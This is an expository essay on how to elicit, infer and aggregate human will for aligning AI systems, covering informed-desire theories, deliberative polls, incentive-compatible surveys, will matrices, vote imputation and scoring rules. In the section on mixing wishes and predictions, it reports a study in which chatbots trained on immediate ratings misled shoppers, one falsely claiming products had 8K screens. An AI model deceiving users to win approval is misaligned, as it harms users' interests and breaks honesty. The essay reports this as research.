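Bob's conversion depends on false beliefs, as do many ordinary preferences. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows all the relevant facts vividly and makes no errors of reasoning. This better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton defines what is good for Lonnie as what the better-informed Lonnie would want him to want.

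David Lewis proposed a related account of value in 1989. He said that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He thought these conditions required the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Someone deciding whether to value a quiet life should therefore imagine as fully as possible what living one would be like.

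Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, applied a similar idea to machines in 2004. In his example, Fred chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

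Konya and colleagues would correct the parts of a will that are misinformed, meaning those that would change if everyone understood reality perfectly. Yudkowsky's proposal goes further than correcting errors. For example, a man who wishes he were less jealous may have no facts wrong, but extrapolating his will would still mean working out what he would want without his jealousy.

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that the idea of a fully informed person is much less clear than it looks. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. But for some Amish people, part of that experience is never having known any other way of living, and someone who already knew every other life could not have it. She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that her final judgment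 would deserve special authority over the ones she made within each life. He also worried that she might see her actual life as we would see a life with severe brain damage, and think her actual self better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised a similar objection in 1995. What a person can appreciate depends on her character, so a shy woman may have to become bold herself to grasp what a bold woman enjoys about her life. Someone able to appreciate every possible life might have to be so different from the shy woman that it is unclear why that person's preferences should matter to the shy woman.

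Railton's account partly answers this objection, because the better-informed person has to say what she would want if she were about to be in her actual self's position. She may have lost her own taste for cheap wine and still want her actual self to enjoy it. But she might still pity her actual self too much to be a good adviser.

A defender of extrapolation can also use it to find out what is good for a person, while leaving open what makes those things good. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's paper, quotes a passage on this distinction. An idealised response might track an independent fact about what is valuable, or it might be what makes something valuable, as such theories usually hold. If extrapolation is used only to estimate what is good for someone, it matters less that no single informed self is authoritative. An AI could model many better-informed versions of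 a woman and act only where most of them agree. But even if they all agreed that she should leave her religion, their agreement would not make leaving it part of her will.

A more modest correction avoids most of these objections. Lonnie only needs to learn that he is dehydrated, and nobody has to imagine him living every possible life. Learning this corrects his prediction about milk without changing his fundamental wish to feel better. Such a correction is harder to defend when the new information would change what someone wants for its own sake, because people may disagree about which facts she should consider and how vividly.

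### How far deliberation moves people

Organised deliberation can test how much information and discussion change what people want, though part of any change may be noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and on average people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. People were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

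Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, based on fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. As Keswani and colleagues note, a system should take account of changes caused by reflection but not those caused by tiredness. The choices alone may not distinguish the two. Someone who stops considering how many children each patient has may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may just want to finish the survey.

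A deliberative poll measures people's opinions before and after a structured discussion, and uses a control group to estimate how much those opinions would have changed without it. In September 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters read briefing materials that presented both sides, discussed five policy areas in small moderated groups, and questioned experts and politicians. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same survey questions but did not attend.

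Some of the changes were large. Among Republicans who attended, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The control group changed much less. Random changes of the kind Keswani and colleagues found would also tend to cancel out across hundreds of people, so they can't explain shifts of about 40 percentage points.

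The comparison does not separate the effect of learning the facts from the effects of meeting opponents face to face or wanting to seem reasonable in front of them. If a will consists of deliberate preferences, people's answers at the end of the weekend are better evidence of it than their answers before. However, the organisers chose the briefing materials and the experts, and different choices might have led people to different answers. They could test this by giving similar groups different balanced briefings and checking whether the groups still reached similar answers.

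## How can deliberate preferences about the future be elicited?

The voters who met in Texas had thought about their answers, but no law depended on what they said. To learn what someone wants, a researcher can ask her, or offer her a choice and make sure she knows the effects of each option. Questions are easy to ask and can cover anything, including the languages spoken in the year 3000. A choice with known effects gives her a reason to be honest, but only about outcomes the researcher can let her decide.

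In *Position*, for example, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to imagine three equally accurate AI systems, one of which reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. About 87 per cent could think of situations in which they would prefer that one. But participants would not receive a system as a result of their answers, so anyone who said yes to please the researchers lost nothing by it.

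### Paying a random price

An ordinary sale reveals only the minimum an item is worth to the buyer. If a woman buys a water filter for $4, it is worth at least $4 to her, but it could be worth $40. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, aims to find the exact figure. The buyer states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the filter at that price. Otherwise, there is no sale. Berry (2011) used this procedure to study demand for a ceramic water filter.

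Suppose the filter is worth $6 to her, and the price is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10:

| Her bid | She buys at | Average gain |
|---:|---|---:|
| $4 | $1 to $4 | (5 + 4 + 3 + 2) / 10 = $1.40 |
| $6 | $1 to $6 | (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 10 = $1.50 |
| $8 | $1 to $8 | (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 2) / 10 = $1.20 |

Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she can't bring the price down by naming a low figure, as she might when haggling. If she bids $4, she misses the chance to buy at $5, and if she bids $8, she may have to pay $8 for something worth $6 to her. Economists call the procedure incentive-compatible, because no other bid can serve her better than the truthful one.

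This holds for people who maximise expected utility and understand the rules. In auctions of this type, Parkhurst and Nowell (2014), in *The Role of Confidence in Truthful Revelation of Private Values*, told participants what the item was worth to them, so the researchers knew which bid was truthful. Participants who felt more confident bid truthfully more often, which suggests that some of the others were confused.

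The woman may bid honestly but hastily if she has not considered how often dirty water makes her children ill. The procedure also works only for things that a researcher can sell to one person and withhold from another, so it cannot be used to find out how much someone values a clean river.

### Surveys that might change something

Economists often use surveys to find out what a clean river is worth to people. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) used standard economic theory to predict how people would answer such surveys. They call a question consequential if people believe their answers might influence a decision they care about. If a question is inconsequential, every answer serves people equally well, so the theory does not predict which one they will give.

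Many economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay "hypothetical bias". In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) consider the term ill-defined. They object that most experiments on it compare real payments with answers to inconsequential questions, and that this comparison reveals nothing about the surveys that governments use.

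They also point out that consequences can give people a reason to mislead. If a charity asks residents whether they would donate towards a new park, someone who wants the park has a reason to say yes, because that may get the project started and she can decide later whether to pay. When the charity collects the money, she has a reason to give little and let her neighbours pay. Her answer then overstates what the park is worth to her, and her donation understates it.

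Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, prove that a voter cannot gain by lying if four conditions hold. She must care about the outcome. The authority must be able to make people pay. The survey must ask for a yes or no to a single project. And an extra yes vote must sometimes make that project more likely and never make it less likely. Let P be the probability that the project goes ahead, U₁ her utility if it does, and U₀ her utility if it does not. Voting against her own preference changes her expected utility by

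(P after the false vote − P after the true vote) × (U₁ − U₀)

If she wants the project, the second bracket is positive, but a false no can't make the first bracket positive. If she doesn't want it, the second bracket is negative, but a false yes can't make the first bracket negative. So she gains nothing by voting falsely, however other people vote.

When an agent votes on several projects, her vote on each must affect only that project. For example, if a council will build either a small park or a large one, someone who would be happy with either may vote against the small one to help the large one.

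Vossler and colleagues also ran an experiment in Quebec, where 220 people each voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland. Each proposal would cost each participant between C$10 and C$75. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to actual planting and payments. One of these groups rolled a die to select a proposal, which then had a chance of going ahead equal to its share of yes votes. The fourth group's votes could not lead to planting or payments, but all four groups knew that policymakers would see the results.

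The group with the die valued three rows of trees along 600 metres of road at an estimated average of C$45.05, while the group that paid nothing valued them at C$59.63, or 32 per cent more. The researchers had given each member of the paying groups C$100 on arrival, and the gap might have been larger if people had been spending their own savings.

The researchers also asked people how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the group that paid nothing, those who expected more influence gave lower values, and the values of those who expected more than a weak influence did not differ significantly from those of the paying groups. This fits the theory, but the group had only 55 members, and people who trust the authorities to listen may differ from the rest in other ways. The proof also doesn't explain why the amount of expected influence would matter, since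 it implies that even a slight chance of influence is enough to make honesty the best policy.

Richer participants were willing to pay more for trees, so the dollar figures don't show whether a rich participant wants the trees more than a poorer one does.

### Clicking on the future

To sense a will, Konya and colleagues require a deliberate, voluntary act with a mutually understood effect on the future. This condition resembles Carson and Groves's idea of a consequential question but is stricter. If a woman wrongly believes that the council will follow a survey, she has as much reason to answer honestly as if she were right. Konya and colleagues also require her belief to be true. This requirement doesn't make her answer more honest, but people who discover that their answers had no effect may not believe the next organiser.

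They propose to record what people will in a "will matrix", which has a row for each person and a column for each item. An item is anything that describes some feature of a possible future, such as a sentence, a video or a virtual-reality tour of a redesigned city. Each entry says how well the item accords with the person's will. Here is a small example, in which 1 means that it does, −1 means that it does not, and a question mark means that nobody has found out:

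| | Trees by the river | A night bus | One world language in 3000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | ? | ? | ? |
| Ben | −1 | ? | ? |
| Chloe | 1 | −1 | ? |

People could fill it in by clicking buttons beside each item. Ana would know that button A makes the item more likely to happen, button B makes it less likely, and button C has no effect.

For this to work, the buttons must really have those effects. Konya and colleagues prove that they do in a simple case. Suppose the town has an AI system that can either plant the trees or start the bus. It adds up each column and carries out the item with the higher total. Let T be the total for the trees and B the total for the bus, with Ana's missing entries counted as 0. When she clicks button A beside the trees, her entry becomes a positive number c, and the trees' lead over the bus becomes

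(T + c) − B = (T − B) + c

The lead has grown by c, so the trees are more likely to win. Button B would make her entry −c and shrink the lead by c. If the system instead asked her to choose between the two, her choice would add b to one total and subtract b from the other, changing the lead by 2b.

The proof assumes that some system uses the matrix. If the town files the results away, Ana's click has no effect. The system must also predict the effects of its actions correctly, and its choice must respond to a change as small as one click. If the trees are 500 clicks behind, one more will not save them. Konya and colleagues deal with this by treating the other people's totals as uncertain, so that a larger lead means a better chance of winning. That is reasonable only if the totals might be almost equal.

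The proof also doesn't show that Ana does best by reporting what she thinks of each item. Suppose she likes both the trees and the bus but prefers the trees. If she clicks button A for both, her clicks cancel out, so she does better to click button B for the bus. That makes sense in her town, where a bus means no trees, but another system using the matrix in a town that can afford both might wrongly infer that she objects to night buses. Vossler and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that each vote affect only one project. Asking Ana to choose between the trees and the bus also avoids it, because her answer records only which she prefers.

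### One voter among millions

Suppose a million other people choose between the trees and the bus, and a coin settles any tie. Ana's vote for the trees makes a difference only if the others are tied, when it raises the trees' chance of winning from one half to 1. How much her vote matters therefore depends on what she knows about the others:

| What Ana knows about the other million votes | Her vote raises the trees' chance by |
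|---|---:|
| Each is equally likely to go either way | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Every possible split is equally likely | About 1 in 2 million |
| Each has a 51 per cent chance of going to the bus | Practically nothing |

If having the trees instead of the bus is worth £1,000 to her, then in the middle case her vote is worth a twentieth of a penny, which is too little to justify an evening spent reading about flood defences. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. She has no reason to lie either, since an honest click takes no longer than a dishonest one. Knowing the effect of her vote can therefore keep her honest, but it doesn't give her a reason to deliberate, which a will requires.

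She has a stronger motive if she cares about other people. If she thinks the right choice is also worth £1,000 to each of the other million, and cares about them as much as about herself, her vote is worth about £500. Some people also enjoy thinking about such questions or feel they ought to.

Organisers can give each person more reason to think by asking fewer people. The Quebec group with the die met in two sessions of about 29 people, so one vote changed the selected proposal's chance of going ahead by more than three percentage points. A few hundred people chosen at random would each have much more reason to think than each of a million voters, but the organisers would learn nothing directly about anyone else's will. The Quebec rule also makes every vote count a little even when opinion is lopsided, because a proposal's chance always rises with its share of the vote. But a proposal that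 only 30 per cent of people support then goes ahead 30 per cent of the time.

### Filling in the gaps

Konya and colleagues calculated how much of a will matrix people could fill in themselves. They imagined that each of 8 billion people contributes one item and that judging an item takes 10 seconds. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a person who did nothing else, even sleep, could judge 3.15 million items:

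3.15 million / 8 billion = 0.04 per cent

A full row would take her 80 billion seconds, or about 2,500 years. At ten minutes a day, it would take about 365,000 years.

These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because many of the 8 billion items would mean nearly the same thing. Someone who has judged "Keep the river clean" hardly needs to judge "Stop polluting the river". But real consultations are also missing many votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 consultations. In the largest, about the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast only about 0.4 per cent of the possible votes on 4,366 proposals.

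Organisers often use a model to predict the missing votes. The consultation platform Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Other models look for people who have voted alike. A more elaborate method gives every person and every item a short list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until they fit the known votes. If u is a person's list and t is an item's, then

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u·t))

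where u·t means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For Ben with the list (2, −1) and the night bus with (1, 0.5), u·t is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the model gives an 82 per cent chance that he agrees.

In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) combined this method with a language model, so that votes on one statement help predict votes on similarly worded ones. They found that the number of votes needed from each person stayed constant as the numbers of people and items grew.

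Researchers test such models by hiding some of the real votes. For each model that needed training, Lequeu and colleagues used 70 per cent of the votes to train it, 15 per cent to choose its settings, and the remaining 15 per cent to test it. Predicting individual votes well did not ensure that a model got the overall results right. In their example, a model predicts three quarters of the hidden votes correctly but lowers a proposal's support from 80 to 40 per cent, which can happen if most of its errors are in the same direction.

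The model that was most accurate overall ranked only fifth at preserving proposals' levels of support. No model in any consultation kept support within the range that the real votes made plausible for more than 95 per cent of proposals. Even the best model misjudged support by an average of about 22 percentage points in whichever group it got most wrong.

However, people chose to cast the hidden votes, and the missing ones may be different. If cyclists vote mainly on cycling, a model could predict their hidden votes well and still be wrong about what they think of school meals. For the same reason, when a model changes a proposal's level of support, it might be correcting for who happened to vote on it. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists another unsolved problem, which is how to estimate a margin of error for totals that include predicted votes.

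A predicted vote does not sense Ben's will under Konya and colleagues' condition, because he has not done anything. They call such entries extrapolated. In their example, if someone's will accords with "Dogs are man's best friend" and "People's friends should not be harmed", it probably also accords with "Dogs should not be harmed". This inference is sensible, but all the evidence comes from the two votes the person cast. Ten real votes and 290 predictions therefore provide less evidence than 300 real votes.

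Ben may also never have thought about night buses. If his will contains only judgments he has actually reached, it has no judgment about night buses to predict. If it also includes judgments he would reach by deliberating, the prediction could be a reasonable guess, but a model trained on hasty clicks will tend to predict what he would click in haste.

Predicted votes also complicate the click proof, because Ana's click can change what the model predicts for other people. Konya and colleagues assume that this effect is small compared with the click. But if most of the entries are predictions, many small changes could outweigh one click. If the model has learned that people like Ben usually disagree with Ana, her vote for the trees could reduce the trees' total.

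### Public consultations on AI

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, people around the world take part in online sessions about AI that last 15 to 60 minutes. The organization's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that more than 10,000 people took part in six dialogues in 2025, and that Meta, the AI company Cohere, and the British and American AI safety institutes were among those that used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations.

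If participants expected someone to act on their answers, the questions were consequential in Carson and Groves's sense. But the dialogues don't seem to meet Konya and colleagues' condition. The organisers' aims include creating an open dataset, informing decisions about AI, supporting new ways to test AI systems, and helping people campaign for shared priorities. These aims don't link any particular answer to a particular result. For example, 28 per cent of participants thought an AI system should go against rules or authorities when it works out that doing so would have better results. A company might respond by building such a system, or an alarmed government might ban it, so it is hard to see how participants could have known which future their answers made more likely.

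Some of the questions measured predictions rather than preferences. For example, 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local representatives, but someone can believe this and still want elected people to decide.

In similar exercises in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute committed to taking the public's views into account. That gives participants more reason to answer honestly, but they still don't know what effect their answers will have. The Collective Intelligence Project also asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in AI, and the process produced 107 criteria for testing AI systems. The effect of taking part was clearer there, but companies could still choose whether to change a system that failed the tests.

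In their 2024 experiment on chatbots and mental health, Konya and colleagues came closer to meeting their own condition. They explained how they would use the data and told participants that the votes would have an important impact. In the final vote, an objective stayed on the list only if it had the support of more than 75 per cent of voters overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group they compared. But the vote did not commit any company to making its chatbot pursue those objectives.

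Konya and colleagues call public support an imperfect measure of will. They suggest instead asking people, after longer deliberation, how much time they would give to achieve an objective. Time may be a fairer measure than money because rich and poor people have the same number of hours in a day, although a single parent with two jobs has less free time than a pensioner.

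## How can an action or outcome be scored against a will?

After people say what they want from a chatbot or a council, someone still has to work out which actions would help achieve it. Konya and colleagues use an alignment score, φ(h, f), to measure how well a possible future f accords with the will of a person h. Actions are harder to score than futures because an action usually makes some futures more likely and others less likely.

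Let p(f) be the probability of future f if nobody takes action a, and p(f | a) its probability if someone does. The action changes the probability by

Δp(f | a) = p(f | a) − p(f)

(The 2024 paper prints p(a) in place of p(f), which is evidently a slip.) The score of the action multiplies each change by the score of the future concerned, and adds the results:

φ(h, a) = Σ φ(h, f) × Δpₕ(f | a)

The small h on the right means that the person predicts these changes herself.

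Alice, the member of the public who rates a chatbot's replies to a sick user, reads a reply that recommends a treatment. She wants the user to recover, so recovery scores 1 and non-recovery −1. She thinks the treatment raises the chance of recovery from 50 to 70 per cent, but in fact it lowers it to 40 per cent. Her forecast and the correct one give the treatment these scores:

(0.2 × 1) + (−0.2 × −1) = 0.4

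(−0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = −0.2

If φ(h, f) is a utility, the score is the expected utility with the action minus the expected utility without it, so its sign depends on what would happen without the action. If the user would otherwise get a better treatment with an 80 per cent chance of success, even Alice's forecast gives a score of −0.2. Adding the same constant to every utility does not change the score, because the changes in probability add up to zero. If recovery scored 2 and non-recovery 0, Alice's forecast would still give 0.4.

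### When wishes and predictions mix

Konya and colleagues use the term "normative-empirical conflation" for mixing what people want with what they predict. It can make people who want the same thing seem to disagree. Someone who wants the user's recovery just as much as Alice does, but forecasts correctly, would vote against the treatment she votes for.

Mixing preferences with forecasts can also make people who want opposite things seem to agree. Suppose a council proposes closing a street to cars. A café owner wants more visitors and thinks the closure will raise the chance of a busier street from 50 to 80 per cent. Her upstairs neighbour wants fewer visitors and thinks it will lower that chance from 50 to 20 per cent. If each person scores the outcome they want as 1 and the other as −1, the closure raises each expected score by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, even though they can't both get what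 they want. If they shared a forecast, whatever it was, these changes would cancel out to 0.

The problem is worse when an AI system can influence the predictions. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce answers people prefer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. Buying a product without the feature a shopper needed had a utility of −1, buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a suitable product had a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

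Training the chatbot on ratings that shoppers gave straight after the conversation made them more satisfied, but their utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K screens, when neither did. When shoppers rated the advice after seeing a simulation of what followed their purchase, training raised both satisfaction and utility. A language model played the shoppers during training, but Liang and colleagues found the same advantage in a study with human users. The simulation may be wrong too, but the chatbot can't get a better rating by misleading the shopper about something the simulation works out separately.

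### From futures to objectives

Konya and colleagues propose asking the public only what they want, and taking the predictions from whoever forecasts best. Ideally, each person would score every possible future, but there are far too many, so people score objectives instead, such as "The user recovers".

Let φ(h, j) be how well objective j accords with a person's will, and let φ(j, f) be 1 if future f achieves the objective and 0 if it does not. The score of a future is then roughly the total for the objectives it achieves:

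φ(h, f) ≈ Σ φ(h, j) × φ(j, f)

For each objective, adding up the changes in probability of all the futures that achieve it gives the change in the probability of the objective itself. The score of an action becomes

φ(h, a) ≈ Σ φ(h, j) × Δp(j | a)

Alice can give a weight of 1 to the user's recovery and 0.5 to the user's keeping her job without knowing what any treatment does. If an expert forecasts that a treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of keeping the job by 30, the treatment scores (1 × −0.1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.05.

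Experts can't assess every chatbot reply, so Konya and colleagues add rules about observable behaviour, such as acknowledging a user's distress immediately. To estimate a reply's effect on an objective, they multiply how closely the reply follows each rule by how much that rule promotes the objective, then add up the results. This assumes that each rule works independently of the others. But correcting a distressed user's mistake may help only if the reply has first acknowledged the distress.

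People may also care about how a chatbot behaves, whatever the consequences. A reply can be compassionate even if the user never recovers. Konya and colleagues' formula has a separate term for such values, which can be calculated without forecasting outcomes.

### Testing the chain

In 2024, Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of mental health questions: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans submitted statements and voted on them, and GPT-4 condensed the most widely supported ones into draft objectives. Seven mental health experts improved the drafts, and about 300 other Americans voted on the result. The final lists included objectives such as "The user avoids impulsive actions".

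The experts then helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question. For every rule and objective, several of them judged whether following the rule would help, hurt or make no difference. To score a reply, the language model GPT-4o rated how closely it followed each rule, from −1 to 1. The researchers averaged these ratings, giving more weight to rules that the experts had linked to the objectives. They tested each link in the chain separately:

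| Link | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From will to objectives | Share of voters who supported each full list of objectives | 96 to 98 per cent |
| From objectives to rules | Share of experts who thought a rule would help, minus the share who thought it would hurt | 0.35 on average |
| From rules to replies | Correlation between the automatic scores and experts' ratings of 65 replies | 0.841 |

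The automatic scores also separated good replies from bad ones well, with an AUC of 0.964. This means that a randomly chosen reply that the experts rated positively has a 96.4 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen reply that they rated negatively.

Support was at least 92 per cent in every demographic group the researchers compared. But support is an imperfect measure of will, because it shows only that few people objected to the lists. The calculation treats every objective as fully in accordance with the public's will, so all of them count equally, even though voters had ranked them. The sample was also unusually keen on AI, with about 29 per cent more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10 per cent in a national survey.

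An earlier process had produced a mental health policy for chatbots that 76 per cent of the public supported. Konya and colleagues suspect that the new lists did better because they left out predictions. That may be part of the explanation, but general aims also usually win more support than detailed policies, and few people would oppose helping users avoid impulsive actions.

The second link has a different weakness. The derivation defines a rule's weight as how much the rule changes the chance of achieving an objective, but in the experiment the weight depended on how many experts thought the rule would help. If every expert agrees that a rule raises the chance of recovery by one percentage point, it gets a weight of 1. If half of them think another rule raises it by 30 points and half see no effect, that rule gets only 0.5.

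The weights made little difference. When the researchers gave every rule the same weight, the correlation fell only from 0.842 to 0.833, which could easily be chance with 65 replies. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the experts judged the rules correctly.

The researchers also did not follow users to see whether they got better, so the experiment did not test the experts' forecasts. It only compared the automatic scores with the experts' opinions of the replies. If the experts share a mistaken belief about what helps, the rules and the ratings will both reflect it. The experts' forecasts are probably still better than Alice's.

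### Adding up items

For a whole outcome, Konya and colleagues proposed a simpler score in 2023. It uses the entries of the will matrix. If wᵢⱼ is the entry for person i and item j, and mⱼₖ is how well item j describes outcome k, then

φ(i, k) = Σ wᵢⱼ × mⱼₖ

One proposal is for language models to predict an action's effects and then compare them with each item in the will. Adding up the items makes the calculation easy, but the total can be wrong even when every item is right.

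If an outcome's score is the sum of the weights of the preferences it satisfies, paraphrases count twice. Suppose Ana gives "Keep the river clean" 0.6 and "Start a night bus" 1, and the town can afford only one. The bus scores higher. Then someone adds "Stop polluting the river", which Ana also gives 0.6. The clean river now scores 1.2, more than the bus, although Ana's will has not changed.

The same thing can happen when developers train chatbots on comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) examines a standard training method that ranks answers by how often, on average, they beat the others. Suppose people choose answer B over A 60 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent, and A over C 75 per cent. A's average is 57.5 per cent and B's is 60, so B comes first. Adding a second version of C with one word changed raises A's average to 63.3 per cent and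 leaves B's at 60, so A comes first.

Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and prove that near-copies then make little difference to the result. A will matrix could likewise give less weight to items that closely resemble others.

This would not help with items that differ in wording but serve the same purpose. Ana needs to get to work, and either a car or a rail pass would do. She gives each 0.8. An additive score gives 1.6 to a future in which she has both, though the second adds almost nothing. A utility function over whole outcomes can give 0.8 to having only one and 0.9 to having both.

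The matrix could include "Ana has a car and a rail pass" as another item, but its entry would have to be −0.7 to bring the total down to 0.9, as if Ana disliked having both. With 30 items, there are also 435 pairs to ask about, and groups of three or more would add to that.

Additive scores can also reintroduce a person's predictions. Someone who opposes nuclear reactors only because she thinks they cause painful deaths from cancer may have entries for both reactors and painful deaths. A future with safe reactors and no painful deaths then loses points for the reactors, though it gives her everything she ultimately wants. Konya and colleagues say that a table is probably not enough to represent such links, and that a network of items may be necessary.

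### Where zero is

A less obvious fault is that the result can depend on where zero is set. Suppose three items have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and the town can provide either the first two or the third. The first two together score higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. If we subtract 0.2 from every weight, the order of the items and the gaps between them stay the same, but the third item now scores higher, by 0.3 to 0.2.

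Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because subtracting a constant lowers each outcome's utility by the same amount, however many good things the outcome contains. If the outcome with the first two items has a utility of 0.6 and the outcome with the third has a utility of 0.5, subtracting 0.2 from both leaves 0.4 and 0.3.

Analysts who help organisations choose projects have made this mistake. *Measurement issues in the evaluation of projects in a project portfolio* (Morton, 2015) gives the example of a medical research institute with £200,000 to spend. It can fund one project that will save 6,000 lives or two that will save 4,000 each. Analysts often score the worst project on the list 0 and the best 1. If the worst would save 3,000 lives, each of the smaller projects scores one third. Together they score two thirds, which is less than the large project's score of 1, though they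 would save 2,000 more lives.

Then someone proposes another project that would save only 1,000 lives. This project now scores zero and each of the smaller projects scores three fifths, so the smaller projects together beat the large one. Adding a proposal that nobody would fund has changed which projects the institute should choose.

Clemen and Smith (2009), in *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis*, recommend scoring the outcome of not doing a project and subtracting that from the project's score. In a will, an item's entry should likewise be the difference between having it and not having it. A zero then means that the person does not mind either way. Even so, adding up items is reasonable only if the value of each does not depend on the others.

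The score that uses objectives needs the same care, because the changes in probability add up to zero across all possible futures but not necessarily across objectives. In the example of the treatment and the job, adding 1 to each objective's weight raises the score from 0.05 to 0.25.

### Measuring will in watts

Konya and colleagues also propose a measure that does not use items. They define humanity's "will power" as the rate at which people use energy in accordance with human will. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and human bodies run on about 1. Konya and colleagues estimate that about 5 of the 20 terawatts are used in accordance with human will.

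The estimate rests on Konya and colleagues' assumption that 60 per cent of the power used in a liberal democracy accords with human will, compared with 30 per cent in an electoral democracy, 15 per cent in an electoral autocracy and 10 per cent in a closed autocracy. They offer no evidence for these figures. If the true figures were half as large, the estimate would fall by nearly half. For countries with no data they use 23 per cent, which they describe as the average of the categories, though the four average 28.75 per cent.

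They also divide the world's power among countries by population. By their own figures, people in most developed countries use more than two and a half times as much energy as the world average. Many of those countries are liberal democracies, so a more accurate division would probably give a higher total with the same assumed fractions.

The proposed aim is a larger share of power used in accordance with human will, rather than a larger amount, because the remaining power could grow faster and work against what people want. At present the share would be 5 out of 20 terawatts, or 25 per cent. It would rise to 30 per cent if 1 terawatt of existing power were redirected to uses that accord with human will. Reaching the same share with new power plants would take about 1.4 terawatts of extra power, all of it used in accordance with human will.

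But energy is a poor guide to how much something matters to people. If better insulation kept homes just as warm with 1 terawatt less, people would get exactly what they willed before, yet the share would fall from 25 per cent (5 out of 20 terawatts) to 21 per cent (4 out of 19). Konya and colleagues accept that energy does not measure every kind of impact. The fractions are also so uncertain that the figure of 5 terawatts is best treated as an illustration of the idea.

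### Adding up people

Scoring an action against the wills of many people requires some way of combining them. In 2024 Konya and colleagues used a simple sum as an example:

φ(H, a) = Σ φ(h, a)

where H is the group and the sum runs over its members. In 2023 they took no firm position on how to combine wills.

Adding up people's scores requires a common scale, which their preferences alone don't provide. If each person clicks a button worth one point, everyone has equal influence, but a slight preference for a night bus counts as much as the preference of someone who will lose her job without it.

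There is a well-known argument for sums of this kind, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a decision-maker who obeys the axioms of expected utility, on behalf of people who all obey them too. If the decision-maker prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

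U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who might turn out to be any member of the group should consider each possibility equally likely. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Without that assumption, the decision-maker would have to favour closing the street because the café owner and her neighbour both do, even though the sum of their utilities gives closing it no advantage under any single forecast.

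Comparisons between two options may not contain enough information to add up people's strengths of preference. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, without knowing who made which choice, no method can always recover even two people's average strength of preference, however many choices they make. In one town, two residents each choose trees over a bus 40 per cent of the time. In another, one resident chooses trees 79.9 per cent of the time and the other 0.1 per cent. Trees win 40 per cent of the time in both towns' records, but if people are noisily rational, the average preference for the bus is about 0.4 in the first town and 2.8 in the second.

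A system may still choose well without knowing the averages exactly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much is lost with a ratio called distortion, which is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. If these are 6 and 3, the distortion is 2. The paper finds that the limits on distortion are much lower when people choose with some randomness, because how often they choose an option then gives some information about how much they want it.

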